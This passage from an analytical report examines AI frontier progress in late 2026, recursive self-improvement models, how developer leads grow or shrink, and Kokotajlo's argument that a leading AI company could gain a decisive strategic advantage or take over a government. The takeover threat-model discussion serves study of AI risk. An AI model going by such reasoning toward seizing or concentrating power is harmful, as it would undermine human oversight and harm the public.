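| November | | Claude Fable 5.2, a record, then GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon |

The frontier kept rising. The ECI record went unbroken for 84 days before Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and for 67 days between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Both gaps are longer than the earlier average of 53 days, but neither is unusual, and most of the 84 days passed before the August halts. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, about twice the gain expected from the trend over 67 days.

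A rival also moved up while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网 reported on 2 November that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place a few days earlier. (TecAdmin gives 10 November as Carbon's release date, which is hard to reconcile with that report.) PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 then passed Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 and claimed that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI chose the conditions of that comparison and left out nine tasks for Fable 5.2. By 26 November, the two companies' best models were tied at 174 on a scoreboard in Parekh's newsletter, *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

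Rivals' progress appears to have offset OpenAI's two training halts, but the halts lasted less than four weeks in total, which is too short to test this properly. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, four weeks of progress adds about 1 point. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, the loss would have been smaller than the 3-point difference between two of Epoch AI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra.

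The effects of the pauses may also come later, because models take months to train. Those released in the autumn reflect decisions from the spring and summer. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, which suggests that much of its training material dates from before the pauses. If the pauses delayed a future model, the delay might not show until 2027.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on public information would have thought the pause was continuing. OpenAI also kept working during the pause, using teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and fixing the flaws they found.

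OpenAI lengthened the delay between its internal and public models when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then shortened it again by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike the halted training, this probably moved some public progress from October to November, adding to the cluster of releases.

Theory does not give a single answer about how rivals respond when one company holds back. In Gan's model, a company's slowdown gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more companies, speed may also do more to decide who wins, which is a reason to speed up. Let $\Pi$ be the prize and $B$ the value that each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the companies start out level and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when

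$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. Gan's main example has three companies and a prize three times as large as $B$, exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown brings no response. With the same prize, two companies would slow down together, while four would partly offset one another. If one of the three companies slows down a great deal, its rivals slow down as well, though only part of the way. The model assumes permanent changes in research effort, so a two-week halt may bring no response at all.

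The August halts may not have been independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic train similar agents and test them on similar tasks, so both may run into the same safety problem within weeks of each other. As models become more capable, this could lead companies to pause at around the same time, even without an agreement.

A longer halt would be a much better test. If the leading developer stopped for six months and no rival took its place, the frontier would fall about 7 ECI points below its trend, more than score uncertainty could easily explain. If rivals were as close behind as they were in 2025 and 2026, the gap should be smaller and close within a few months.

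## What happens if AI speeds up the research of whoever leads?

In most of the calculations so far, a lucky jump does not change how soon the next one arrives. That assumption fails if AI does part of the research, because a developer with a better model can use it to find the next improvement sooner. Deviations from the trend, and gaps between developers, could then compound instead of cancelling out.

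### When luck compounds

Suppose a developer starts out averaging $\mu$ one-point jumps a year, and each jump permanently raises that rate by a fraction $\varphi$ of its original level. Expected growth becomes exponential, and its scatter after $T$ years is

$$\text{scatter} = \sqrt{\frac{\varphi}{1 - e^{-\varphi\mu T}}}$$

With four jumps a year at the start, the results are:

| Period | No feedback | Each jump adds 5% to the rate | Each jump adds 10% to the rate |
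|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 years | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| 30 years | 9% | 22% | 32% |

With feedback, the series no longer becomes smooth over long periods. The scatter never falls below $\sqrt{\varphi}$, because luck in the first few years affects all later growth.

Gaps between developers persist for the same reason. If three equal developers share nothing and have no feedback, each one's fraction of all jumps settles at a third. With 10% feedback, the fractions settle at random levels, typically about 8 percentage points from a third.

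The fraction $\varphi$ is the net result of two opposing effects. A developer that has moved ahead has a better research tool, but it has also used up some of the easier improvements. If the second effect is stronger, $\varphi$ is negative, and growth slows after a lucky jump, bringing the developer back towards its trend, much as a large record delays the next one in Jones's model.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

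*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, works out which effect is stronger. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, $A$, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Research increases $A$ at a rate $\dot{A}$. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

Higher efficiency affects research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, with elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$. It also raises capability $C$, with elasticity $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, and more capable AI speeds up research, with elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if the total is above 1:

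$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Suppose the two parts are 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of 1.2. A 10% rise in efficiency then increases the amount research adds each year by about 12%. Because that amount has grown faster than efficiency itself, the percentage growth rate rises. If the total is 0.8, the yearly addition increases by only about 8%, and the growth rate falls. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the first part alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

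The same condition decides what happens to a lucky jump. Below 1 its effect fades, and above 1 it compounds.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

1. **The return to research** is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
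2. **Capability's response to efficiency** is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase, or 4.5 points per doubling. The figure comes from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores.
3. **Research effort's response to capability** is the unknown. The product exceeds 1 if this term is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15.

Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if one more ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

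The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% growth per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research productivity should rise less than staff productivity because research also needs chips for experiments.

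The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates of that rate range from 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale (less for small models) to tenfold. The last column below shows a check of four rates against the ECI, using the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute quoted earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Implied ECI growth per year |
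|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 15 points |
| 3-fold | 15% | 16 points |
| 6-fold | 9% | 21 points |
| 10-fold | 7% | 24 points |

At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, the threshold drops to roughly the estimated 9%. The two lowest rates best fit the actual ECI trend of about 14 points a year, which suggests a threshold of 15% or slightly more. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it grew fivefold while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 23%.

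The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the current value is probably higher because better models help AI researchers far more now than they did in the days of GPT-2. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can make the whole more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts* because AI is better at work that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, than at designing new kinds of network. During a spurt, the frontier would rise steeply, then return to slower growth.

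The paper's equations describe one research system, which could be a company or a whole economy, and all the variables change smoothly. The equations don't include random discoveries, releases or rival developers. The paper mentions competition only when it remarks that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power. A separate calculation is needed to see what happens to a lead.

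### A three-point lead

Take two developers with equal staff and chips, one of which has just moved 3 ECI points ahead. When they are level, research on algorithms brings each of them 7 points a year. For each point of lead, assume that:

- the leader's better AI makes its research faster by a percentage $f$;
- the leader's next improvements are 15% harder to find, in line with the calibration above;
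- the follower gains $s$ extra points a year by copying the leader.

For small leads, the gap $d$ then changes at a rate of

$$\dot{d} = \left[\,7\,(f - 0.15) - s\,\right] d$$

The table compares no copying ($s = 0$) with copying that would halve the lead every year if nothing else changed it ($s = 0.69$). All these parameters are illustrative.

| Private feedback per point ($f$) | Copying | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
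|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | None | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9% | Halves the lead yearly | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | None | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% | Halves the lead yearly | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | Halves the lead yearly | 4.3 | 6.1 |

When feedback is 9%, the lead shrinks even if the follower learns nothing from the leader, because the follower still has easier improvements to find. If the follower copies the leader, the lead grows only when feedback exceeds about 25%. Between 15% and 25%, both developers accelerate while the gap between them closes, so self-sustaining acceleration doesn't by itself produce a runaway leader.

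Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model of several developers. Each developer's advances raise its own later productivity and, to varying degrees, that of the others. For two identical developers, call these effects $p$ and $q$, scaled so that a value of 1 just offsets the growing difficulty of research. Joint progress amplifies itself if $p + q > 1$, while a gap between the developers grows only if $p - q > 1$. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, neither developer could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together can, and any lead shrinks over time.

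Burtsev also simulates three developers with different amounts of sharing. When they are closed and the leader starts exactly at its own threshold, their capabilities gradually diverge. When they share much more, the group as a whole is above its threshold even though no single developer is above its own. Although the open group puts 20% less effort into research, it goes from an assumed human-like level of capability to an assumed superhuman one in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group. Burtsev chose the parameters to separate the mechanisms, so these times are not forecasts.

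### Could gradual progress still give one developer a decisive lead?

Many people who expect AI to progress gradually also expect power to stay spread out. On their view, trade and copying keep rivals close behind, and coalitions counterbalance whoever is in front. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed this. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to take over the world, whether or not the leader tries. His argument, in its later and clearer form, is:

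1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for such an advantage.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and one could well exist in AI.
4. The leader could keep it for a few years by hoarding its discoveries, attracting the best staff and investors, and lobbying for rules that hold back competitors.

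In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later corrected the fourth step, where he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every developer keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same, just as two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart get farther apart but stay three seconds apart. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research, faster public research shrinks its lead in time dramatically. At 14 ECI points a year, a 3-point lead is worth 11 weeks. If everyone's pace doubles, the same lead is worth less than six weeks.

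He decided that his original argument was wrong but still accepted its conclusion. He thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI's 79% share of the frontier's gains until mid-2026 does not necessarily mean it meets that condition, because a new record can rest largely on public research, and rivals usually matched OpenAI's records within a few months.

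Paul Christiano, whom defenders of the diffusion view often cite, accepted part of the argument. He thought a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and would need less time to do so as progress sped up, but he did not expect a company to do this. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government instead of fighting it.

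A commenter on the review challenged the diffusion view, arguing that leaks, spying and staff moves depend on people and may not speed up when AI speeds up research. A developer could then accumulate more secret ideas before any got out. In the two-developer example, $f$ would rise while $s$ stayed the same. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in time.

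A different commenter pointed out that each capability has its own easy improvements, so it may advance in a burst once someone pursues it seriously, and that different developers will pursue different capabilities. Kokotajlo suggested, without confidence, that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts might average out by the law of large numbers into smooth progress, spread fairly evenly among the competitors.

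The averaging works only if the capabilities advance independently, and feedback makes them less independent. A developer with a large lead in AI research can use it to improve its other capabilities, so luck in one area spreads to the others. In early September 2026, OpenAI had the best model in mathematics and Anthropic the best in software engineering. If software engineering matters more for AI research than mathematics does, Anthropic's lead should count for more in predicting who would be ahead a year later.

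### What developers report about their own research

The strongest claims about feedback come from the developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported several measures of how much Claude was contributing to its research:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 in 2024 (baseline) | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
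| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April 2026 |
| Claude's suggested next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% with the best model of November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

These figures measure different things, and none of them is the 15% or 9% used in the calibration. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The training-code test has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and a growth spurt is likely in that kind of work. The comparison with researchers used 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had taken a detour, with another copy of Claude as the judge.

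The fourfold productivity figure comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true effect to have been somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to assess risk, and pointed out that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a newer index, Anthropic's measure of the share of its research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

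According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI found the models worth running, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research went.

### Has the pace doubled?

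Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic would cross it if capabilities were advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI were a plausible cause. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. That estimate did not establish a sustained doubling. The figure in the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was about 1.7.

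The most independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

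The estimate may be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could grow if AI takes over more of the research. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times allows for more of these doubts.

METR is independent and takes no payment from developers, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that developers give it access to their models. Its data came from Anthropic, which removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. NDTV also reports disagreements within METR's team.

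Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

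The pace of progress can double without the acceleration being self-sustaining. In the calibrated model, 9% feedback is 0.6 of the 15% threshold. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, each extra point of yearly growth eventually adds another 0.6 points, which add another 0.36, and so on. Growth then settles at $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5, times the original pace. METR's 1.9 is therefore consistent with both feedback below the threshold and the early part of a runaway process. Cotra notes that simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one doubling does not show that it will.

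Newer staff estimates don't settle this either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling amounts to more than 15% per ECI point only if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher. For comparison, Anthropic's public models gained nearly 12 points between June and November, and a doubling over that many points would amount to about 6% per point.

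### Is the feedback private?

Speeding up widens Anthropic's lead only if its rivals speed up less. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Most of the benchmark evidence came from a single model, Mythos, whose strength may have been due to an unusually large increase in compute.

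METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have sped up too. Public results don't show one developer pulling far ahead, since OpenAI's best model had matched Anthropic's on one ECI scoreboard by late November. But Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, and the gap between the companies' internal models could be larger or smaller than the public one.

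Anthropic evidently believes that some of its advantage is private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals had not yet found everything behind the speed-up but could copy much of it once they learned how it worked. Secrecy would then keep $s$ low for a while, and the lead could grow at levels of feedback that would otherwise let rivals catch up.
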